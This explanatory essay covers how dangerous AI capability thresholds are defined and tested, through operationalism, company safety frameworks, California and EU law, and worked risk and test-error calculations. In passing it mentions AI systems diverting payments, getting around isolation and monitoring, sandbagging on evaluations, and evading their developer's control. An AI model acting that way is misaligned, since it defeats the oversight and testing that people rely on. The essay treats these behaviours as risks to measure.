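# Operational definitions of dangerous AI capability thresholds, and the case of AI conflict over resources

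## What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an AI system at which a set response is due, such as a stronger safeguard, a pause in development or a legal duty. AI companies began publishing such thresholds in 2023, and California law now requires the largest developers to explain theirs in public. The people who write a threshold usually start from something they fear and work towards something a tester can check. Two sentences about danger from AI show how far apart those ends are:

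> AI could start wars over resources.

> The model can give a novice meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

The sentence about novices condenses a threshold from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for handling severe risks. The threshold combines an actor (a person with a basic technical background, using the model), a baseline (what that person could have done with the tools of 2021) and a result (the ability to create a known threat). The framework requires OpenAI to tighten security around such a model during development and to have safeguards against misuse in place before outside users get access.

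The sentence about wars has no such parts. "AI" might mean a weapon, an adviser to a general, or a system acting on nobody's orders. "Could" might mean anything from a remote possibility to a forecast. Evidence for or against the sentence, short of an actual war, is hard to identify, and nobody would have to do anything in particular if it were true. The sentence may still be true, and may well concern the greater danger, but it doesn't specify anything to test.

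OpenAI's threshold, however, doesn't specify how much help counts as "meaningful". To decide, the company uses proxy tests, measurable tasks whose results stand in for an ability that nobody can safely test directly. It sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have crossed the threshold. An internal committee then weighs those scores with the other evidence and makes what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment". So even a well-worded threshold needs a procedure for applying it, and philosophers of science have argued for a century about how a procedure relates to the thing it measures.

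### Operational definitions

An operational definition fixes the procedure or observation that decides whether a term applies. The idea goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who asked in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) what physicists mean by the length of an object. He argued that they know what they mean if they can find the length of any object, which requires doing something, such as laying a ruler along it. Once they have settled what to do, they have fully explained length. He generalised that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations".

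Bridgman criticized concepts like Newton's absolute time, which Newton described as flowing evenly without regard to anything external. Every way of measuring time compares one process with another, so no operation can measure absolute time. Bridgman concluded that the concept was meaningless rather than false.

Astronomers cannot measure the distance to the Moon with a ruler, so they time a beam of light there and back. If a concept is its operations, the ruler and the light beam give two concepts of length. Bridgman accepted this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts that he allowed the shared name only as a practical convenience, for cases where both methods work and their results agree. Most philosophers disagreed. People who time light to the Moon take themselves to be measuring the same thing that rulers measure, and they can discover that one method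 is less accurate than another, which would be impossible if each method defined its own concept. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner, though sympathetic to the project, wrote in *The Operational Analysis of Psychological Terms* that Bridgman's equation of concept and operations "cannot be taken literally". Philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard the full doctrine as extreme and outmoded.

AI testing needs only the modest part of operationalism, the requirement that anyone who uses a term state how to tell when it applies. For example, a model might pass a test by answering a set of virology questions correctly, but the test may be a poor guide to whether the model could help a novice make a weapon.

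Bridgman produced pressures in his laboratory nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. Every known gauge broke at those pressures, so he had to keep inventing new ones. AI developers now face a version of this problem. In the February 2026 version history of its safety policy, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it added that ruling this out with confidence "is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

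### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Suppose a firm uses an AI system to pay its suppliers, and the owner worries that the system might divert money to an account of its own. The owner has three separate things to find out.

Capability is what the system is able to do. A tester builds a mock bank, instructs the system to divert a payment, gives it the best available tools and watches whether it succeeds. Propensity is what the system tends to do. To measure it, the tester gives the system only ordinary instructions about invoices in the same mock bank and counts how often it misdirects money over many runs. Opportunity is the access and authority the system has, such as whether it holds the bank password and can release a payment without a human signature. Assessing opportunity requires reading the firm's permissions, because testing the model does not reveal them.

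A theft needs all of them together, and elementary probability gives the relation:

$$P(\text{theft}) = P(\text{access}) \times P(\text{attempt} \mid \text{access}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{access, attempt})$$

A capability test measures only the last factor. If any factor is close to zero, so is the product. This is why a firm can run a very capable system if a second person must approve its actions, and why a high score on a capability test does not predict theft. But the factors are not independent. A system good enough at hacking can obtain a password that nobody gave it, so its capability increases its opportunity. OpenAI worries that one of its own models with strong cyber skills might get around the isolation and monitoring that the company relies on to contain every other risk.

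A person who misuses a model supplies the intent and often the equipment, so the threshold about novices can refer only to the model's capability. OpenAI tests versions of the model that almost never refuse, to estimate what a determined user could get from it.

A system that acts on its own account is harder to capture in this way, and developers' policies reflect this. OpenAI lists several arguments that a company might offer for the safety of a misaligned model, meaning one whose aims differ from those its developers intended. The company might show that the model cannot carry out long tasks unaided (capability), that it reliably follows human values or instructions (propensity), or that it lacks access to any channel through which it could do harm (opportunity). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further and includes access in the threshold itself. Its threshold for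 misaligned systems covers AI that people rely on heavily, that has "extensive access to sensitive assets" and that has a moderate capacity for subterfuge. The same model could therefore meet the threshold at one company but not at another.

Most thresholds instead leave the model's access unspecified. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that a model called Astra had reached the company's highest cyber threshold. The claim was about what Astra can do "with the right tools and access".

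### Kinds of line

Thresholds can also be based on training compute, risk or outcomes instead of capabilities. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, compares these approaches.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a computer performs while a model learns. Legislators like it because developers can count it before anyone has tested the model. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the following figures. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training exceeds $10^{25}$ operations. California and New York set their threshold ten times higher, at $10^{26}$, and reserve the heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The choice of threshold greatly affects how many models are covered.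 The research group Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above $10^{25}$ by June 2025, and far fewer exceed $10^{26}$.

Training compute does not measure what a model can do. Better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less compute, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold while a larger, harmless one exceeds it. A count of training operations also leaves out the tools that users later attach to the model. The Frontier Model Forum considers compute useful at best as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. That seems right, and it is roughly how the EU presumption works.

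A risk threshold sets a maximum probability for a harm of a given size. Aviation regulators, for example, limit the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can estimate that chance because they have long records of flights and engineers understand how aircraft fail. An AI regulator could write a similar rule, such as a chance of less than one in 100,000 per year of an accident that kills a thousand people, but would have no record of past accidents from which to estimate the chance. In principle, a risk threshold is still the most important kind, because it accounts for everything that affects the risk, including safeguards, which can lower the risk without changing the model's capability.

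Outcome thresholds are defined by the catastrophes a model could enable. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), Meta describes scenarios that would be sufficient to produce a catastrophic outcome and asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" any of them. Scenarios go out of date more slowly than lists of skills, which helps when models change every few months, but the method misses any scenario that nobody thought to write down. Also, if "uniquely" is read strictly, a model that only matches a competitor's released model does not uniquely enable anything, however dangerous both are.

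Capability thresholds are a compromise between risk thresholds and compute thresholds. A tester can run the model and see what it does, which is easier than estimating the probability of harm, and the result tracks danger more closely than a count of training operations does. Capability thresholds don't account for who uses the model after release, what they connect it to, or how well others defend themselves. Companies have settled on them mostly because they are the best thresholds anyone can currently measure.

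A political "red line" is a public demand that AI systems never do something, or that people never use them for it, whatever the benefits. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. An earlier statement, from a 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, included a line against AI systems that unduly increase their own power and influence. Red lines can cover conduct and use, which capability thresholds leave out, and a society can use them to state what it refuses to accept without first estimating a probability. But a red line alone provides no way to detect violations. A court or a treaty body could perhaps rule on whether an increase in power was undue, but no tester could determine that by examining a model. A red line becomes enforceable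 when somebody gives it an operational definition, which usually turns it into one of the other kinds of threshold.

### If this ability, then that safeguard

In their policies, companies commit to having specific safeguards in place before the next step if a model reaches a capability threshold. At OpenAI, a model that reaches a "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs them during development, and OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

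Naming the ability and the response in advance helps partly because good security takes a long time to build. It also guards against improvised decisions, since the company then has less room to argue, when a finished product is ready for release, that the ability is harmless after all.

A capability level serves no purpose unless reaching it triggers a response. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023) included "low" and "medium" levels. OpenAI removed them in 2025 because they had played no part in its operations, and kept the two levels that, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, "map to specific operational commitments".

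The "if" condition can be met before there is proof that a model has crossed the threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra's early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. It tightened its security controls and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. The definite finding that Astra had crossed the threshold came on 1 September. If the rule had required that finding first, the model would have run under weaker controls for more than three weeks while testers gathered evidence.

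### From company policies to law

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first on 19 September that year, with a scale of "AI Safety Levels" loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. OpenAI published its first version on 18 December.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies, nine of them with capability thresholds. The dangers they covered most often were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

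Governments then began to build on what companies had written. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable tiers of risk in terms of capabilities, and may also include propensities or risk estimates. At least one tier must be a level the model has not yet reached. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, which the law defines, but lets them choose the thresholds. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices line up with both sets of rules.

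Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or the required safeguards were already in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current text separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers will determine how fast the industry moves.

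That is a serious argument, but accepting it means giving up much of the conditional form's appeal, which was a promise that holds when it is hard to keep. Anthropic has kept a narrower promise. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

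OpenAI is also revising its policy framework to connect monitoring, alignment and security across both training and release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed this plan and said the company had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks.

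## How a feared outcome is turned into a testable statement

The early company policies gave little of the reasoning behind their thresholds. Carnegie Endowment (2024), in a paper that calls such thresholds "tripwires", noted that existing ones came with "little explanation of how they were arrived at". It hoped that companies would eventually ground them in public analyses of which threats are credible, what would reduce them and what the precautions cost. Developers have explained more since then, enough to reconstruct the usual route from a fear to a test:

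1. Choose a harm and say how large it must be to count.
2. Trace the ways in which an AI system could bring it about.
3. Find the step at which attackers, or AI systems acting alone, now fail.
4. State the ability that would get them past that step.
5. Choose proxy tests for the ability.
6. Attach a response to the result.

Nobody works through this list strictly in order. People revise the ability when they can't find a test for it, and they sometimes start from something a model has just learned to do and ask what harm it could lead to.

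### How large a harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers "severe harm", which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The company deliberately set this threshold high and handles smaller harms through other policies. Governments plan for emergencies on a roughly similar scale. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the UK's National Risk Register calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage.

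California's SB 53 sets a much lower threshold for harm. The bill, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

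That list can matter more than the numbers. Suppose a gang steers a model through every stage of an attack on a bank and does $2 billion of damage. On a plain reading, the cyberattack clause would not cover the attack, because the gang supervised the model. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so lawful military use of AI by the United States would not count, however many people it killed.

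New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without giving a figure. It describes a risk that can spread at scale and significantly affect the EU market, through a model's reach or through its effects on areas such as public health, security and fundamental rights. The Code of Practice names four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

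Anthropic also declines to put a number on "catastrophic risk". It uses the term in what it calls the plain meaning of the words and deals with statutory definitions in separate documents. Its examples are existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which suggests a threshold well above OpenAI's. In one place it gives a comparison, saying that the novel weapons that concern it are those that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

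| Policy or law | People | Money | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | thousands dead or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars | five criteria, described below |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion of property | single incident, listed conduct |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | no number | no number | significant impact that can spread at scale |
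| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | no number | no number | plain meaning of "catastrophic" |

OpenAI now uses two of these definitions at once. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy the Californian and European rules, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. That death toll is at least forty times smaller than the one in the *Preparedness Framework*. Yet the middle tier for biological and chemical weapons repeats the novice threshold almost word for word, and the top tier for cyberattacks repeats the older document's Critical threshold. If OpenAI had calculated its thresholds from the size of the harm, they should have changed. The likelier explanation is that a model able to help a novice make a biological weapon could easily cause enough harm to meet both definitions, so the same wording works for both. If so, the size of the harm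 determines which dangers get a threshold but has little influence on how capable a model must be to reach it.

### Which risks get a threshold

Size is only one of OpenAI's tests for including a risk. The company calls an area of ability a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, to a severe harm.
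- Measurable: testers can build or adopt evaluations of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model in the area ends in harm of the size given above.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI, at least not at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it after it begins.

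The qualification "net new" is important because it excludes existing dangers. A lone novice's ability to make a nerve agent would count as net new, even though states could make nerve agents long before 2021.

Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement currently meet all five criteria. OpenAI measures models against these categories before each release the framework covers and prepares safeguards in advance. It puts abilities that fall short of the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm into Research Categories, where it promises to work on threat models and tests and to publish summaries where it can. The 2025 framework lists five Research Categories: acting over long periods without direction, deliberately underperforming in tests (sandbagging), surviving and replicating independently, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons.

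Measurability is the criterion most open to criticism. The Frontier Model Forum's similar list of features that qualify a risk for a threshold includes added risk compared with existing tools, severity, a credible path to harm, and speed or irreversibility, but not measurability. A harm can be just as serious when nobody has devised a test for it. If companies set thresholds only where tests exist, then which dangers get safeguards depends on what can currently be tested, and the easiest abilities to test are those that resemble exam tasks.

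OpenAI's implicit reply is that Research Categories exist for these cases. A threshold that nobody can test would trigger nothing, so it is sensible to fund the missing research and make the category a tracked one later. This answer is better than it first appears, because some Research Categories already affect how OpenAI treats the tracked ones. If a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI suggests finding a test that overcomes it, or else assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's capabilities. If a model reaches a High or Critical threshold in any tracked category, OpenAI calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment because of concerns about long-range autonomy.

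No Research Category has a threshold of its own, and OpenAI describes the responses attached to these categories as "potential". Nuclear weapons therefore have no threshold, though few harms are larger. OpenAI leaves them in a Research Category partly because it cannot fully study weapons development outside a classified setting. The decision is tolerable because a builder still needs fissile material, which a model's advice can't supply.

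OpenAI's 2023 framework had thresholds for persuasion, but the 2025 version left it out of both lists. OpenAI argued that persuasion risks don't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them need a response from society as a whole. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, agrees that society also has to respond but denies that this lets OpenAI "off the hook". The critique is right on this narrow point, because the Research Categories can't address a harm that OpenAI has left out of them.

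European rules have since brought the subject back. OpenAI's framework for legal compliance includes harmful manipulation, such as election interference, but does not describe what a model at each tier could do, so someone still has to devise a way to measure the harm. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release will work better than testing before it.

### Finding the step that holds people back

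Analysts next work out how an AI system could contribute to a given harm on the list. They call this threat modelling, a practice AI developers adopted from cybersecurity and national security. According to the Frontier Model Forum, analysts can start with a disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and work back to what a model might add, or they can start with a model's abilities and project how someone might misuse them. Good threat modelling does both, using expert surveys, tabletop exercises and the history of comparable technologies. It produces a specific scenario, such as people of low or moderate skill making a known chemical weapon with a model's help, and a list of the tasks they would need help with.

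Most tasks in such a scenario don't matter much. An invented example shows why. Suppose that an attack has three stages: obtaining materials, producing a weapon and releasing it. A typical group of novices has a 10% chance of getting through the first stage, a 2% chance of getting through the second if it reaches it, and a 50% chance at the third. Its overall chance is

$$0.10 \times 0.02 \times 0.50 = 0.001,$$

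or 0.1%. Now give the group perfect help with one stage. Perfect help with the release doubles the overall chance, to 0.2%. Perfect help in obtaining materials raises it tenfold, to 1%. Perfect help with production raises it fiftyfold, to 5%. In general, removing a stage that people pass with probability $p$ multiplies their overall chance by $1/p$, so the stage they fail most often is the one to watch. A threshold for this scenario should describe a model that gets novices through production.

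Some thresholds are defined explicitly in terms of the bottleneck. For novel weapons, Anthropic considers the main barrier to be a shortage of specialists, of whom there are perhaps hundreds worldwide, and its threshold is a model that could replace them for a well-funded team.

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, has proposed something similar for models that act on their own. It looks for "but for" skills, without which a model could not carry out a given action, and arranges them from basic abilities to those close to catastrophe. A developer could then see that a model was approaching a threshold well before the model reached it.

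All this assumes that analysts have found the right bottleneck, and often they can't be sure. METR (2024) wrote that testing AI systems that act autonomously was difficult partly because nobody knew which abilities various harmful activities require, or how the world would respond to different attacks. If an analyst picks the wrong step, the company will monitor an ability that makes little difference. The bottleneck can also move. In the invented example, once novices can reliably produce the weapon, obtaining materials becomes the hardest stage. Screening customers more carefully at the point of sale would then reduce the danger more than any further work on the production stage.

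### The parts of a threshold sentence

The next step is to describe the ability that removes the bottleneck. A complete threshold sentence specifies who acts, what they do, what they could have done without the model, how much the model helps, how large the result is and how much of the work people do themselves. OpenAI's novice threshold covers most of these, and small changes to its wording have large effects on how capable a model must be to reach it. In the table below, "higher" means that the model must be more capable.

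| Part | OpenAI's wording, condensed | Changed wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | novice with a basic technical background | expert | Higher: experts need less help with known weapons, so the model must add more |
| Task | create a known threat | create a novel threat | Higher: published methods no longer suffice |
| Baseline | tools available in 2021 | best AI models of 2023 | Higher: help that those models already gave stops counting |
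| Degree of help | meaningful | any | Lower: one useful correction would be enough |
| Scale | none stated | able to kill thousands | Higher: help with a weapon that endangers a few people stops counting |
| Human involvement | the novice does the work | no human intervention | Higher: the model must run the equipment itself |

AI developers use these alternatives in their own thresholds. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology uses the terms "expert", "novel" and "without human intervention". Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for its novel-weapons threshold, and for ordinary weapons it adds a condition about scale, "serious potential for catastrophic damages". It also asks whether people could deploy the weapon as well as make it, which raises the threshold again by adding a stage at which they might fail.

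A word or two can also change when other thresholds apply. OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks refers to "reasonably hardened" targets and its Critical threshold to "hardened" ones, so the word "reasonably" helps determine whether OpenAI has to halt development. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research applies if the company observes "or expects" a doubling in the rate of progress. Without "or expects", the threshold would apply only after the acceleration had happened.

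A threshold that joins two conditions with "or" is easier to reach than one that uses either condition alone. OpenAI's Critical thresholds all have this form. It is sensible where a danger can arise in more than one way, because a model that meets only one of the conditions can still be dangerous.

### From the sentence to a test and a response

Tests usually follow the stages of the threat model. OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages, from the initial idea to release, and asks the model for sensitive information at each. It runs such automated tests on every model its framework covers. If the results leave doubt, its advisers can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. The Carnegie Endowment proposed pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest evaluation of the relevant ability, so that a company knows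 what evidence it would need to decide whether a model has that ability.

Easy tests are more useful for showing that a model is below a threshold than for showing that it has reached one. A model that lacks a skill the attack requires can't help with that part of the attack, but the attack may still fail for other reasons even if the model has the skill. OpenAI accepts that some of its evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that it has.

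METR argued for a continuous scale with evenly spaced steps, rather than only a pass or fail result. Developers could use the scale to forecast when a model would reach a given level and to express a safety margin as a distance. A single pass-fail threshold doesn't allow this, because a model just below it gets the same result as a model far below it.

The last step is to specify what the company will do if a model crosses the threshold. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls such promises "if-then commitments". The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes whether a model could enable extreme harm without extra safeguards from whether it is safe enough to train further or release with those safeguards in place. OpenAI likewise writes separate reports on a model's capabilities and its safeguards. A model that crosses a capability threshold may therefore still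 be safe enough to release, but the company has to show that its safeguards are adequate.

Responding to a crossed threshold can be expensive, which gives companies a reason to want thresholds high. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Companies can also put off working out the response. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need. At the time, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It was still rewriting the framework in mid-August 2026, two weeks before it placed Astra at the Critical level.

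### Deriving the threshold from a tolerated risk

The steps so far identify the kind of ability that matters, but not how much of it is too much. The phrase "meaningful help" leaves that amount undefined. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung suggest that a company first state how much risk it will accept. For example, it might say that a model must not raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. The company would then work out what a model would have to be able to do to add that much risk, and make this its capability threshold. It would rely mainly on the capability threshold for day-to-day decisions.

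The arithmetic is simple. Let $N$ be the number of attempts a year, $D$ the deaths that a successful attack causes, $p_0$ the chance that an attempt succeeds now, and $T$ the number of extra expected deaths a year that someone has decided to tolerate. If the model changes only the chance of success, the highest acceptable chance is

$$p_{\max} = p_0 + \frac{T}{N \times D}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that groups make 10 attempts a year, each success kills 10,000 people, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, as in the earlier example. Expected deaths are $10 \times 10{,}000 \times 0.001 = 100$ a year. If the tolerance is 100 extra expected deaths a year, the total may rise to 200, so the chance of success may rise only to 0.2%.

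If the model helps with only one of the three stages, production, the overall chance doubles when novices' success at that stage rises from 2% to 4%. So a model would meet the capability threshold if it got 4% of novices through production. This is hard to test, because a trial would need over a thousand people in each group to tell 4% from 2% reliably.

If groups make only one attempt a year, the same tolerance allows an attempt's chance of success to rise by one percentage point, to 1.1%, and the chance of success at the production stage to rise to 22%. A model that was far over the threshold at ten attempts a year is now well under it. The only difference is how many people want to carry out an attack, which no test of the model can measure.

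The calculation also shows that the threshold sentences assume the model doesn't change the number of attempts. A capable model might encourage people to try who otherwise wouldn't. If it doubled the attempts from 10 to 20 a year, expected deaths would reach 200 even if nobody's chance of success improved. That would use up the whole tolerance, so the model could not be allowed to improve anyone's chance of success at all.

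Critics can object that nobody knows $N$, $D$ or $p_0$ to within a factor of ten, so a threshold calculated from them is a guess. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung concede that risk estimates are unreliable, and for that reason they don't recommend basing decisions directly on them. The Frontier Model Forum adds that the numbers developers do have often come from experts' opinions. But someone who writes "meaningful help" without any calculation is also making assumptions about how many attackers there are and how much damage they would do, without stating them. If the estimates are written down, a critic who thinks the threshold is too high can say whether they disagree about the attackers, the weapon or the tolerance.

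The formula also needs a fixed baseline. Suppose that each new model is allowed to add 100 expected deaths a year compared with whatever is already on the market. In the invented example, each release can raise the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. After ten releases, the chance has risen from 0.1% to 1.1% and expected deaths from 100 a year to 1,100, although every company stayed within its tolerance. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". It also says that a developer who keeps a fixed baseline may fall behind competitors who don't, and it regards the choice of baseline as unresolved.

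OpenAI uses a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021, but it may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase overall risk, then announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. SB 53 prevents one form of risk creep. It excludes harm from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, but only if the source is not a foundation model, the broad class to which chatbots belong, so a developer can't excuse its model's output by showing that a rival's model gives the same answer.

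### Who sets the tolerance

Experts can estimate how many groups might attempt an attack and how much a model would help them, but they cannot determine from their expertise that 100 extra deaths a year are acceptable and 1,000 are not. The acceptable number depends on what people get in exchange, such as new medicines from the same biological skills, and on whether those who bear the risk also benefit.

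It also depends on how people feel about disasters. In the example with ten attempts a year, 100 extra expected deaths per year means roughly one extra attack per century that kills 10,000 people. Someone who knows the averages are equal might still accept a technology that causes 100 deaths a year in scattered accidents but refuse one that carries this risk.

At present, the companies mostly decide whether their own safeguards are sufficient. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them. These people know the models best, but they also stand to profit from releasing them, and most of the people who would die in an attack have no say.

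Companies acknowledge the problem to some extent. The Frontier Model Forum, which the developers fund, writes that acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit require "inclusive public discourse". Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally judge whether a developer's case for safety is good enough. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds, but want companies to set them in the meantime.

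Legislators have so far done only part of this work. They have set how much harm counts as a catastrophe, which was plainly a political choice. A California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 gives the threshold as more than 100 people dead or seriously injured. Another Assembly analysis, from September 2025, gives it as more than 50 after amendments. The alternative threshold of $1 billion in damage did not change.

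But SB 53 sets no limit on how probable such a catastrophe may be. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. A state inspector could use those powers to find out whether a company had kept to its own risk tolerance, but the law provides no figure for judging whether that tolerance was too high.

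From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the terms that determine which models and developers the law covers, but this review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk.

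## What counts as evidence that a threshold has been crossed

*Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published by the AI company xAI, reports that its model Grok 4.20 answered 54% of the questions correctly on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, compared with 22% for human experts. It adds that experts working within their own specialty would probably beat the human baseline. The model therefore does better than typical virologists on these questions, but by an uncertain amount. A threshold concerns something else, such as whether a novice could make a weapon with the model's help, and no formula converts the test score into an answer to that question.

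### From a score to a finding

Developers bridge the gap with further tests and expert judgement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three methods. In a relative assessment, testers run a new model and an older one on the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. If the new model does consistently worse than a model the company already considers safe to release, testing can usually stop there. In a bottleneck assessment, testers test the model for the particular skill that experts think attackers lack. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a harmless stand-in for a long stretch of an attack, some with the model and some without, and testers compare how far they get. A simulation gives useful evidence even if the experts have picked the wrong bottleneck, but it takes far longer than a benchmark.

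According to the Forum, one of the most challenging parts of a bottleneck assessment is deciding what score shows that the bottleneck is gone. Developers often use human experts as the reference and conclude that the bottleneck remains if a novice with the model still performs well below an expert on the key tasks. This assumes that danger starts only near expert level, which may be wrong where mediocre work is enough to cause harm.

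The people in charge, such as OpenAI's leaders, then have to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. A finding that it has requires positive evidence of the ability, and a finding that it has not requires evidence that the model lacks something essential. If they have neither, they can say only that the evidence does not rule the ability out. More testing could settle the question either way, but a company may need to act before then, as OpenAI did when it tightened security around Astra.

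### What a reassuring result leaves open

A model that passes a test may still be over the threshold. In an example with invented numbers, a company's experts put the chance that a model is over the threshold at 20% before testing. Their test misses 30% of the models that are over the threshold and wrongly flags 10% of those that are under it. If the test doesn't flag the model, the chance that it is over the threshold is still about 8%.

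Imagine 1,000 models in this position. Of the 200 that are over the line, the test flags 140 and misses 60. Of the 800 that are under it, the test flags 80 and clears 720. It therefore clears 780 models, including 60 that are over the line:

$$P(\text{over} \mid \text{cleared}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.06}{0.78} \approx 7.7\%$$

Clearing a model cuts the probability that it is over the threshold from 20% to 7.7%, so one cleared model in thirteen is still over it. Of the 220 flagged models, only 140, or 64%, are over it. A company that wanted to be 95% sure before making a definite finding couldn't make one after either result.

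A second test helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. A model that two such tests have cleared has a 2.7% chance of being over the threshold. But if both tests miss exactly the same models, perhaps because the testers used the same poor prompts, the chance stays at 7.7% no matter how many such tests they run.

The error rates also depend on a choice. Most tests produce a score, and the company decides which score counts as a flag. Suppose that a lower cut-off would reduce misses from 30% to 5% but increase false alarms from 10% to 40%:

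| Per 1,000 models | Higher cut-off | Lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Models over the line that the test misses | 60 | 10 |
| False alarms | 80 | 320 |
| Chance that a cleared model is over the line | 7.7% | 2.0% |

The lower cut-off prevents 50 misses and causes 240 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss does more than 4.8 times as much harm as a false alarm. A false alarm leads to a delay or some unnecessary safeguards, while a miss could contribute to thousands of deaths. The Frontier Model Forum reaches the same conclusion without a calculation, noting that developers may prefer to send too many models for further testing because missing a harmful ability has worse consequences.

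The same reasoning can show that a test is pointless. With the higher cut-off, the test clears 12 models that are under the line for each one that is over it. If missing a model over the line is more than 12 times as bad as applying unnecessary safeguards, the company should apply the safeguards even to the models that the test cleared. The test result would then not affect the company's decision, and the company would need a better test to justify leaving any model without safeguards.

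### Whether the test measures the danger

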